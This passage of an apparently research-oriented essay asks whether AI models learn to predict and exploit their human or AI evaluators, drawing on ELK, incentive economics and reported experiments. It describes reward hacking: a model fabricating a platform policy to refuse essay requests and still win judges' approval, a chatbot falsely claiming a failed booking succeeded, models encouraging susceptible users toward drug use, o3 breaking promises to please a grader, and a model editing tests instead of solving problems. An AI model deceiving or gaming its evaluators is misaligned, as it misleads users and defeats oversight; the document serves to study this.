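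Judging by the fine-tuned Qwen model, this kind of training has side effects. On most measures, the model distorted people's answers less than Claude Opus 5.5 did with the same interviews and surveys, but in the economic games it was too generous instead of too rational. Park and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training data, so a model of people in general would need very broad data. A developer couldn't assume that training on gambles and survey answers would teach a model how reviewers read code.

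### From respondents to evaluators

A model seeking approval can predict a panel's decision much more reliably than a single reviewer's. Suppose reviewers approve anything that scores 7 or more, and the shared part of a patch's score is 7.5. With the invented variances and normally distributed scores, a randomly chosen reviewer has about a 76% chance of approving the patch. If approval depends on the average score from ten reviewers, the chance is about 99%. For a patch with a shared score of 6.5, the chances are about 24% and 1%.

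A panel therefore protects well against work that reviewers generally recognise as slightly too poor, because such work rarely gets through by luck. It does not protect against a flaw they all overlook. If the panel's shared score for a tidy patch that loses edits is 7.5, the model can predict approval with near certainty.

To predict one named reviewer's verdicts, the model also has to predict how she differs from the average. Suppose nine in ten reviewers overlook lost edits, but she notices them. A model with information only about how people in general judge would predict that she will approve the patch, and the results on unusual people suggest that it might still predict this when given some information about her. Training on her verdicts would gradually correct the prediction, if there were enough of them and the model could identify them as hers.

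A reviewer's verdict on AI work is easier to predict than a survey answer in some ways and harder in others. A survey respondent reports an opinion or preference, often on a subject the model has learned about only from what people have said. A reviewer judges a patch that the model wrote and may understand better than she does, so the model has more information about what she is judging. The model may also receive thousands of rewards that depend on her verdicts or those of people like her, whereas the twins received no feedback on the answers they had to predict.

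Other differences make evaluators harder to simulate than survey respondents. An interview helps to predict someone's survey answers because people can describe their politics or their jobs, but a reviewer can't describe what she fails to notice. Her standards may also change over time. Zhang and Ma told twins the date and the news of the day in a survey repeated during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the predictions barely improved. In the closest test with evaluators, by He and colleagues, a few examples of an annotator's verdicts on chatbot answers also gave only a small advantage. The model in that test at least saw the same two answers as the annotator, whereas a reviewer at work may know things about a patch that aren't in the code.

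## Information the evaluator holds and the model lacks

Hidden evaluator information is any fact, check or criterion that affects a verdict and that the model cannot observe. For example, a reviewer might reject a sound patch because she heard over lunch that the feature is cancelled, which the model could not have learned from the code. Such information is the clearest reason to doubt the third premise, that the verdict depends only on things the model can learn.

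Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem. Paul Meehl, who did much to show that formulas often predict people's behavior better than clinicians do, pointed out an exception in the 1950s. A formula might predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better.

The formula can still give the right odds. Given enough records of cinema-goers, its probabilities will account for the few who stay at home for some such reason. Likewise, a model can learn how often the reviewer refuses sound patches because of something she heard, which is enough for probabilistic simulation but not for exact simulation.

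### What the model might not know

A *private fact*, such as the cancelled feature, often has nothing to do with the quality of the patch. It lowers the chance of approval for good and bad patches alike, so it makes the model's predictions less certain but gives the model no reason to write a different patch.

An *undisclosed criterion* is a rule that a reviewer applies to every patch without stating it. For example, she might reject any patch that comes without its own tests. A model can learn the rule from her verdicts because she applies it repeatedly.

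The evaluator may make a *private random choice*, such as rolling a die to decide which patches to test. The model can learn from her past verdicts how often she tests, but not which patch she will test next, and even she doesn't know that until she rolls.

*Later discovery* works differently, because the missing fact concerns the patch. Suppose the reviewer waits to see how a patch performs before she scores it, and a patch that loses edits has a 12% chance of being found out in any month of use. After one month she will know about 12% of such defects. After a year she will know about

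1 − 0.88¹² ≈ 78%

of them. The model can't observe the future either, but it may be better placed than she is to estimate these chances, since it may know that the defect is there. To predict a verdict that depends on how the work turned out, a model has to predict how the work will turn out. Waiting therefore brings her verdict closer to the truth, and the model gains less by knowing where she would have looked.

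The evaluator has to wait a year, and some flaws never come to light. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which sets out the rules of the 2022 competition, requires every proposal to handle a case in which tampering has cut the camera and controls off from the world and replaced them with a convincing simulation. No later action would reveal that anything is wrong.

### A secret test

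Suppose the reviewer tests 20% of patches, chosen by a die, and never says which. An honest patch earns an average reward of 0.7. A polished but defective one earns 1 if she doesn't test it and loses c if she does, because the test always exposes the defect. The defective patch earns on average

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × c = 0.8 − 0.2c.

The defective patch averages less than the 0.7 for honest work when the penalty c is greater than 0.5. If the penalty is 1, the defective patch averages 0.6, so honest work earns more reward. If the penalty is 0.2, it averages 0.76, and a model trained to maximise reward would get more by submitting the defective patch every time, even though it never knows which patches the evaluator will test.

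A model can know exactly how often a reviewer tests its patches without knowing which ones she will test. If she announced her choice, the model could do honest work on those patches and cut corners on the rest, whatever the penalty for getting caught. If she keeps it secret, cutting corners on any patch risks the penalty. That protects her only if the penalty is severe enough.

If she tests a fraction t of patches, the penalty must exceed (0.3 − t) / t, which is 2 at a test rate of 10% and 29 at 1%. If she tests more than 30%, she needs no penalty, because earning nothing for a caught patch is enough of a deterrent.

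Uncertainty about the testing rate adds no protection on average. A model that thinks rates of 10% and 30% are equally likely should expect the same reward from its next patch as one that knows the rate is 20%. Very rare tests can also fail to discourage a model during training, however large the penalty, because the model may never receive it. If the evaluator tests 1% of patches, a model that submits 100 defective ones has a 37% chance of never being penalized.

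The calculation also assumes that the test always finds the defect. If it finds only half of such defects, testing 20% of patches is equivalent to testing 10% with a perfect test, and the penalty has to exceed 2 instead of 0.5. If the test never has two people save the same record at once, it finds no lost edits, so neither secrecy nor a huge penalty changes what the model gains from leaving out the protection against them.

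### When to announce the rules

Economists have studied a similar choice for teachers, police forces and employers. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked whether a school should announce what an exam will cover, and worked out the answer using the example of speeding drivers.

Suppose 20 police cars each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth 1 to a driver on each mile. If the positions are secret, she faces a 20% risk of a fine on every mile where she speeds. She slows down everywhere if the fine is above 5. If the fine is 3, speeding costs her an average of 0.6 per mile, so she speeds along the whole road. Announcing the positions would at least make her slow down on the 20 watched miles.

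The better policy therefore depends on whether the hidden threat is strong enough to work everywhere. Lazear concluded that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the desired behaviour difficult. For struggling pupils, this means announcing exactly what the exam requires, whereas more able pupils learn more when the requirements are vaguer.

With a penalty of 0.2, the reviewer is like the police with the small fine. Secretly testing 20% of her patches deters nothing. She would do better to announce which patches she will test, because then at least those would be honest.

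Concentrating the tests in time may work better still. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that occasional periods of unusually intense policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. At a penalty of 0.2, the reviewer deters defective patches only if she tests more than 25% of all patches. She could test just over 25% in nearly four weeks out of five and none in the rest. If the model knew which kind of week it was, almost 80% of patches would be honest, with the same number of tests.

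### Hiding how much each part counts

An evaluator can also disclose her criteria but not their weights. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. The paper also describes how *U.S. News* published the formula for its ranking of American law schools, including the weights, and some schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise median test scores or created jobs for their own graduates to improve the employment figures.

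In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employee works on two tasks. One type of employee finds the first task easier, and the other finds the second easier. The employer wants effort on both tasks but can't tell the types apart. Under an ordinary contract, pay is a fixed sum plus a known rate for measured performance on each task. They prove that no menu of such contracts can get both types to work on both tasks. To get employees to work on the task they find harder, the employer has to pay more for it. But that contract is even more attractive to the type who finds that task easy, who will take it and work only on that task.

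The opaque contract leaves the rates to a coin. With equal probability, the employer pays either

α + βx₁ + kβx₂ or α + βx₂ + kβx₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on the two tasks, α is the fixed sum, β sets the strength of the incentive, and k, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much the less-favoured task counts. The employee knows both formulas but not which one will apply. If he dislikes risk, he will insure himself by dividing his effort more evenly.

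This insurance costs the employer something, because a risk-averse employee wants higher pay for accepting an uncertain reward. For any opaque contract, there is a transparent one that produces the same total effort with less risk. Some transparent contract is therefore better for the employer if any of the following holds:

- she knows which task the employee finds easier
- he doesn't mind risk enough to work on both tasks
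- she doesn't value balanced effort enough.

Opacity works best when the employee only slightly prefers one task, when he strongly dislikes risk and measurement is accurate, or when errors in measuring the two tasks are highly correlated. In the limit, it can earn the employer as much as if she knew his preference.

The condition about risk is the difficult one for training a model. Suppose a coding model has ten units of effort to divide between writing comments and protecting against lost edits. Each unit adds 1.2 points if spent on comments and 1 point if spent on protection, but a coin toss decides which of the two the reviewer scores. Putting all the effort into comments scores 12 or 0, for an average of 6. An even split scores 6 or 5, for an average of 5.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the higher average, so the model will work only on comments even though the result of the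 coin toss is hidden from it.

A different reward could create the missing risk aversion. If the reward is the square root of the score, the one-sided patch, which concentrates on comments, averages about 1.73 and the balanced patch about 2.34. A pass mark of 5 can have the same effect, because the balanced patch always passes and the one-sided patch passes half the time. But with a pass mark of 7, the balanced patch always fails, so the shape of the reward matters as much as the secrecy.

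Ederer and colleagues find the same outcome whether the employer promises beforehand to toss a coin between the formulas or chooses one while the employee is working. If she chooses after seeing his performance, he has a further reason to balance his effort, because the task he favours is then less likely to be the one that pays well. In the coding example, a reviewer who always scored the weaker part would give 0 to the patch with only comments and 5 to the balanced one. Even a model that maximizes only its average score would then put some work into both parts.

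Opacity adds noise to the scores used in training, though it doesn't require paying a model extra for bearing risk, as it might with a human worker. Suppose a patch would score 8 for its comments and 4 for its protection. If a coin flip decides which part is scored, the average score is 6, with a standard deviation of 2. If the reviewer's own inconsistency has a standard deviation of 1, the coin flip raises the variance of the score from 1 to 5. By the earlier formula, telling two versions of a model apart on patches like these would take five times as many ratings, which slows the learning of good habits as well as bad ones.

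### How scoring gives criteria away

A model can soon infer a reviewer's undisclosed criterion if she keeps applying it. Suppose she uses one of 1,000 possible rules, each equally likely. A yes-or-no verdict can at best rule out half of the remaining rules, so about ten perfectly consistent verdicts could be enough to identify hers, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Noise makes the verdicts less informative. If 20% of them are reversed at random, each carries at most

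1 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.28

bits of information, where one bit is what a perfectly consistent yes or no can provide. Identifying one rule in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the model would need at least 36 verdicts on average. Ordinary patches are far from ideal experiments, and training might need thousands to learn the same thing. Still, developers often do have thousands of verdicts, and random noise only delays the discovery.

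The rule can also leak without anyone telling the model about it or the model stating it. If patches with their own tests keep scoring higher, training will make such patches more common. This is good if the reviewer wanted tests in the first place, but a problem if she used them as a substitute for something harder to check. For example, if she counts the tests as a rough sign of care, the model may learn to supply many trivial ones.

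The evaluator can change her criterion before the model has learned it, so that her past verdicts are less useful for predicting new ones. But a model that has learned how she tends to choose criteria can still estimate which one she is likely to use next. Private random choices are safer in this respect. If she rolls a fair die to decide whether to run a test, a model that has seen a thousand past rolls can estimate precisely how often she tests, but it can't use them to predict the next roll.

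### Labels from someone who knows more

Christiano and colleagues considered whether hidden information could stop a model from learning to simulate its evaluator. In their SmartVault example, a reporter answers questions about the diamond and might become a human simulator instead of telling the truth. They imagine that a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person, who watches the video and sees the actions. The operator provides the labels because she knows what she did.

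In the example of the hundred camera vulnerabilities, the observer doesn't think of the one the operator used, so a reporter that simulates the observer will contradict the label. The direct translator will usually match the label, so training favours honesty in this case.

The objection to this proposal is that the operator's plan is not well hidden from the reporter. She chose it using ordinary human concepts, and the observer could understand it if she explained it. A reporter could therefore make the best inference it can with those concepts, checking for all hundred vulnerabilities. It would then go wrong only where the predictor itself failed to recognise the tampering, and the direct translator would go wrong there too, so no training example would favour the translator.

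Such a reporter now simulates an idealised person who has thought of everything a human could think of, instead of the observer. It is safer than one that repeats the observer's oversights, because it would report the use of any of the hundred vulnerabilities. It fails only when the vault's AI relies on something entirely outside human concepts.

Next, AI assistants could extend those concepts by running experiments, proposing hypotheses and explaining the results, so that the operator learns things no human knows today. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. The operator could then use an attack that can't be understood with the old concepts, and a reporter limited to those concepts would get the label wrong.

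*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that training a network to predict may take less computing than gaining the same knowledge through anything resembling science. A future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing to train than one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The goal is a method that takes only slightly more computing than training the vault's AI without safeguards. Within that limit, the assistants might not be able to teach people everything the AI has learned. A reporter that reasons with the best concepts people could reach would match every label and still miss an attack that those concepts don't cover.

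Researchers could also search directly for the concepts that would let people predict the videos best. But those concepts might include nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and it is unclear how anyone using them could say whether the diamond is safe.

Some competitors proposed a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping that a reporter trained on the less careful ones would learn to answer truthfully. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter might instead learn to answer as a more careful evaluator would, one who still misses some tampering. The Center's human simulator is very far along such a series, at the limit of a process in which AI helps people train AI that helps people train more AI. The Center concedes that such a simulator may be too slow or complex to arise, or may answer every question correctly, but says that someone would have to show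 this.

The better informed the evaluator a model has to simulate, the less it resembles a model that has merely learned what one tired reviewer overlooks. These replies show that better-informed labels can't guarantee honesty in the worst case, but they also imply that such labels would remove many ordinary blind spots, including any that the operator or her assistants know how to create on purpose.

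### Withholding what the reporter would need

The operator's plan leaves traces in the actions and the video, which the reporter also receives. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggested withholding the evidence itself from the reporter. One camera would give a blurred or partial picture of the room, and another a sharp, complete one. Developers would train a weak predictor on the first and a strong predictor on the second. They would then train the reporter to report what the weak predictor believes, using labels from evaluators who have the strong predictor's help. The reporter couldn't repeat the evaluators' reasoning step by step, because it would never receive the picture they reasoned from.

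The Alignment Research Center responded to similar proposals, which would randomly remove parts of the reporter's input. It argued that the reporter could still learn to give the best possible answer under uncertainty, taking into account that people label only the cases they feel sure about.

Suppose a certain blurred picture comes up many times. In 30% of those cases the sharp picture clearly shows the diamond, in 10% it clearly shows an empty pedestal, and in 60% people can't tell and leave the case out. Among the labelled cases, the diamond is present

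0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

of the time. If the reporter has no other evidence, it can do no better than give a 75% chance that the label will be "present". It has simulated the evaluators probabilistically without seeing what they saw. The Center grants that guessing at missing input can be harder than reasoning from the full picture, but points out that an honest reporter would face the same difficulty.

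Withholding the sharp picture may still do some good. To guess what the evaluator saw in it, the reporter has to work out what is probably in the room, and the predictor's knowledge of the room helps with that. The reporter's guess about what she believes will differ from its guess about the truth only where even the sharp picture would mislead her. As with the operator, the evaluator's advantage reduces the number of cases in which simulation and honesty give different answers, but does not eliminate them.

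### Evaluators who react to being predicted

An evaluator might also try to be unpredictable. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a chooser who wants above all to prove any prediction of her choice wrong. If she knows the same facts and laws of psychology as the predictor and can calculate as well, she can work out the prediction and do the opposite, even if the predictor keeps it secret. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, whether or not the laws of nature determine them.

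In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations. Each could finish if the other's calculation had a fixed length. But the predictor has to follow the chooser's calculation, which includes her copy of the predictor's, and she has to follow the predictor's calculation, which includes its copy of hers. Giving either of them more time can increase the time the other needs, so there may be no amount of time that is enough for both.

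Suppose a reviewer has an hour to make a decision and wants to do the opposite of what a model predicts. If she can reproduce the prediction in twenty minutes, she can do the opposite, and the prediction fails. If reproducing it would take three hours, she has to decide on other grounds, and the model may be able to predict her decision. Trying to defy the model therefore gives her no general protection if it is much more capable than she is and doesn't reveal its predictions.

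But if she can see the prediction, she doesn't need much intelligence to make it wrong. Even a simple device can do it. A lamp wired to light up when someone enters the prediction "off", and to stay dark when someone enters "on", will make either prediction wrong. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), used the paradox to distinguish predictors inside the world from an observer outside it. In a fully determined world, the outside observer could predict everything, but a predictor inside it can't always predict the rest.

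Victor Gijsbers, in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2021), connected the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can say, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The standard proof uses the same trick as the lamp. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that runs the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. A chooser can therefore defeat a particular predictor if she can get its answer in time to act on it, but we can't assume she has that access.

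Even a public prediction can be correct if it is a probability and the evaluator reacts gradually. Herbert Simon made this point about election forecasts in 1954. Suppose that when the reviewer hears that her chance of approving a patch is p, she becomes more critical, and her actual chance falls to 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 80% would make itself wrong, because she would then approve only half the time. But a forecast of 60% would be right, since

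0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

If the evaluator's chance of approving changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, there is always a forecast that remains correct after she hears it. There may be no such forecast if she approves whenever the forecast chance of approval is below 50% and refuses otherwise. But if she tosses a coin when she hears "50%", that forecast becomes correct.

Reviewers don't normally see a model's predictions, but they do see its work. After finding several lost edits, the reviewer may start testing for them, and a model trained on her earlier verdicts will mispredict her new ones until it learns from them. Because she is reacting to what the model did, the new tests can come too late for patches she has already approved, and they depend on someone noticing the pattern.

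### What a private die protects

An evaluator can make her choices unpredictable by tossing a coin or rolling a die, without having to out-calculate the model. If she privately rolls a fair die to decide which patches to test, even the most capable model can't predict which ones she will pick. But it can know the odds, which are enough for a model trained to maximise average reward.

Her secret can therefore be very small. In the earlier example, honest work pays better whenever the test rate is above

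0.3 / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1, that is 15%. She could tell everyone that she tests 20% of patches, how she chooses them and what the penalty is, as long as she keeps each roll private until the work is finished. Rolling a die is also better than picking patches herself, because people who try to choose at random tend to avoid repeats, and a model could learn that habit from the record.

Choosing the evaluators at random gives similar protection. Suppose a developer has 100 experts and sends each patch to a random committee of 50, which decides by majority. There are about 10²⁹ possible committees, too many to study one by one. If 45 of the experts would notice a defect, the result depends on the draw, and the model can predict only the odds. But if 80 of the 100 overlook lost edits, no committee can have more than 20 members who notice them, so a patch with that defect always passes.

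## How much simulation is enough to exploit an evaluator

Exploiting evaluators may take much less accuracy than simulating them, because a model can get a commonly overlooked defect past a committee without knowing who is on it. In simple cases, one can calculate the difference in accuracy required.

### The best of sixteen drafts

Suppose a coding model writes 16 drafts of a patch, predicts the reviewer's score for each, and submits the draft with the highest prediction. Measure predictions and scores in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that both follow normal distributions and correlate at r. A draft whose prediction is p above average will then get a score that averages r × p above average. The highest of 16 predictions is about 1.77 above average, so

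expected gain in score = 1.77 × r.

With the invented variances, r could reach 0.71 for a population model and 0.89 for a person model. The table also gives the chance of approval if the pass mark is one standard deviation above the average draft's score.

| How the model picks a draft | Correlation with the score | Expected gain | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 16% |
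| By true quality | 0.45 | 0.79 | 41% |
| With a population model | 0.71 | 1.25 | 62% |
| With the best possible person model | 0.89 | 1.58 | 81% |
| With exact simulation | 1 | 1.77 | 94% |

A model with no information specific to this reviewer gets 79% of the gain available to one that predicts her as well as possible. Writing more drafts could make up the difference. With 256 drafts, the highest prediction is about 2.83 above average, so a correlation of 0.56 would be enough for a gain of 1.58.

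The row for true quality matters most for safety. In an earlier example, the reviewer's individual scores correlated with the true quality of patches at about 0.45, so a model that could identify the best of its 16 drafts and honestly submitted it would gain only 0.79. A model gains more from predicting the reviewer than from knowing the truth once its predictions correlate with her scores more strongly than quality does, which is easy to achieve if she is unreliable. If her scores correlated with quality at 0.8, a population model would gain less than the honest choice.

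The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues set a low bar of this kind, since a program's result on two easy tests predicted their approval better than its correctness did. The formula is only a rough guide here because their verdicts were yes or no.

Some of the extra approval reflects better drafts. The reviewer's average scores correlated with quality at 0.50, so choosing drafts with the best person model would raise their true quality by about 0.88 standard deviations (1.77 × 0.50). Choosing them by true quality would have raised it by 1.77.

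### When selection finds the predictor's mistakes

The formula assumes that the correlation is the same for the drafts with the highest predictions as for the rest. It may not be, because a very high prediction can mean either that the reviewer would love the draft or that the predictor has badly overestimated it.

Suppose one draft in a thousand contains no working code, only comments to the effect that the work is finished and tested. The population model scores such a draft five standard deviations above average, but the reviewer scores it five below. These drafts are so rare that they lower the overall correlation only from 0.71 to about 0.67. If the AI model chooses among 16 drafts, it will seldom find one, so its expected gain falls only from 1.25 to 1.15 standard deviations. If it chooses among 1,000, it has a 63% chance of submitting one, which brings its expected score to about 2.3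 standard deviations below average, worse than if it picked at random.

Past a certain point, further effort to raise the predicted score lowers the real one. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning can reach that point faster than choosing among drafts, because it makes whatever scored well more common in the next round.

If the reviewer scores the submitted patches herself, she will give the empty ones low scores, and training will correct the model's prediction of what she likes. If the rewards come from a developer's reward model instead, nothing corrects the mistake until someone looks at the output. Over-optimisation therefore limits a model that trains against a copy of the evaluator much more than one that trains on her own verdicts.

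Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to study the problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed a 2023 design by Gao and colleagues, who had one model play the real evaluator and trained others to predict its scores. In the 2023 experiments, the predicted scores kept rising during training while the real ones began to fall.

In the newer study, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, played the real evaluator and scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then trained three chatbots to please the smaller judges. The largest of these judges, which gave a score without reasoning first, had an agreement of 87.8 with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect. Most of the chatbots eventually got the maximum score of 9 from judges of this kind, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed.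 Larger judges delayed the collapse without preventing it. Penalising the chatbots for moving too far from their original behaviour didn't help. Giving the judge a checklist written by gpt-oss-120b for each question raised agreement to 89.7 but didn't help either.

High agreement on ordinary answers thus did not prevent a determined search from finding exceptions. This is a serious obstacle for a model that tries to win approval with an imperfect simulation.

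### A weak model that fooled stronger judges

The results were very different with the smaller judges that reasoned before giving a score. Liu and colleagues trained one such judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then to match its scores. They trained another of the same size only to match the scores. The two judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1. Yet gpt-oss-120b also gave very high scores to chatbots trained against the first judge, and low scores to those trained against the second.

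The chatbots scored well without becoming good at answering questions. The most successful, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, it replied that platform policy forbade it to write text, marked its response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. It then made up a policy that banned the request. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them followed this pattern. They rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave high scores.

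The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above several leading models of 2025. Its win rate on the benchmark's hard questions was lower, at 39%.

The two reasoning judges plausibly differed because the imitator had learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its way of reasoning, so a trick that worked on one also worked on the other. If so, a simulation's accuracy on ordinary cases matters less than whether it fails on the same cases as the evaluator.

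The experiment also shows that a model can exploit an evaluator without being more capable than it. Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than either gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, and nothing suggests that it could have predicted their verdicts in general. The real scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps of training and then rose sharply, as one would expect if the model had found something that worked by chance and then repeated it. But the judges were AI models, and few people who had asked for an essay would be satisfied with an invented rule against essays.

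### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence about people. Half of their study was about programming. In the other half, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. For this task, Wen and colleagues used two ordinary reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

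Training raised approval by 6.0 percentage points with the specialised reward model and by 9.4 with the general one, while correctness barely improved. The clearest measure is how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
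|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and the bonus scheme paid them more for correct verdicts. They also put in no less effort. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, although with only ten students, the programming result was barely significant.

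A control experiment supports the idea that the faulty reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The trained models had learned to avoid the signs that usually reveal a wrong answer. On the reading task, the original model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end. The trained model argued consistently, and its invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. On the programming task, the trained model's programs contained fewer of the obvious errors that the students looked for first. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on running tests. Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, even though the model had never seen those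 tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the student accepted only the trained model's program.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict the students' tests. But reinforcement alone could also explain the result, because simple tests resemble one another. A program that passes the two simplest tests in a collection will probably pass most of the simple tests a student thinks of. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than chance on theirs. This is weak evidence against deliberate deception, because the probe may not work on a different model.

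In either case, the training produced usable simulation in models with only seven billion parameters. The reading-task model, based on Llama 2, can hardly have been more capable than the people judging it. They had three minutes and a long passage to read, and these constraints explain much of the success that the argument from superior capability attributes to the model's understanding. Wen and colleagues note that they did not vary the evaluators' ability, so the study can't show how much better people would have done with more time or expertise.

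*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in what models say. Training of the same general kind raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a set of shopping scenarios, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). A model can use all four without detailed knowledge of the customer.

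### Finding the two users in a hundred

The exploits described so far were the same for everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn to exploit some people and behave well with the rest. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

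In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to using drugs. Susceptible users would reward encouragement, while the rest would reward good advice. Each conversation began with background about the user, which usually implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the background no longer described susceptible users as gullible, as long as something still distinguished the two groups.

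Even a minority of 2% can influence training. Suppose every user gives +1 to the response she likes and −1 to the other. Good advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, encouragement for everyone earns −0.96, and giving each group what it likes earns 1. That is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone, but the model can gain it without losing any reward in the other 98% of conversations, because it can change its behaviour with the minority alone.

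In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove problematic conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

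This resembles a very coarse person model. The chatbot had to sort users into two groups and learn one response for each. The simulated users' reactions may also have been easier to learn than real people's, because in most settings the same Llama model supplied both the chatbot and the users' ratings. This is less of a concern because the harmful behaviour also appeared when Williams and colleagues trained models from another family, Gemma 2. They ran no tests on real users, partly for ethical reasons.

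The researchers themselves note that the result may not carry over to paid evaluators, because a model usually can't tell one from another unless they chat with it before scoring its answers.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Habits like these could all come from trial and error. To find out whether a model uses its beliefs about whoever scores it, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues tested this with the promise-breaking task described at the start. Reversing what o3 believed about the grader changed its rate of promise-breaking by 78 percentage points in the late version and by only 16 in the early one.

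The invented documents always gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. This rules out the more innocent explanation that the model inferred its developers shared the grader's preference and acted to please them. When the late version broke its promise, it followed the grader's preference even though this went against what it had read about its developers' wishes.

After reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the late version broke its promises 87% of the time. That was close to its rate before it read any documents, perhaps because it already assumed the grader rewarded this. Most of the gap between the two copies came from the other one, which became far more honest when it thought honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators.

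They also tested preferences with no moral weight, such as single or double quotation marks in code. For each of four versions of o3, they trained 36 copies on documents that set two of four authorities against each other: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence relative to the others increased as o3's training went on, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader's influence grew only because later versions were better at absorbing documents, which should have increased the influence of every authority.

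Models that had learned to cheat also responded more to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it began editing the tests instead of solving the problems. When documents reversed the grader's stated preference on one point of coding style, the original model's behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the cheating model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. In the same comparison, Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller increase, from 2 points to 15.

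These results show that a model can represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader wants. Such a model could change its behaviour as soon as it learned something new about an evaluator, without further trial and error, much as Anthropic's model did after only reading about reward-model errors.

These results are not evidence that a model can simulate a person accurately, since the grader was an automated program and the documents explicitly stated what it rewarded. The trend also comes from a single training run, on versions of o3 without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

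### Unspoken reasoning about graders

Models sometimes write about their graders unprompted. In tests designed to bring this out, the two o3 versions did so in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The higher figure for actions suggests that written reasoning doesn't reveal everything, so researchers have begun to study the models' internals.

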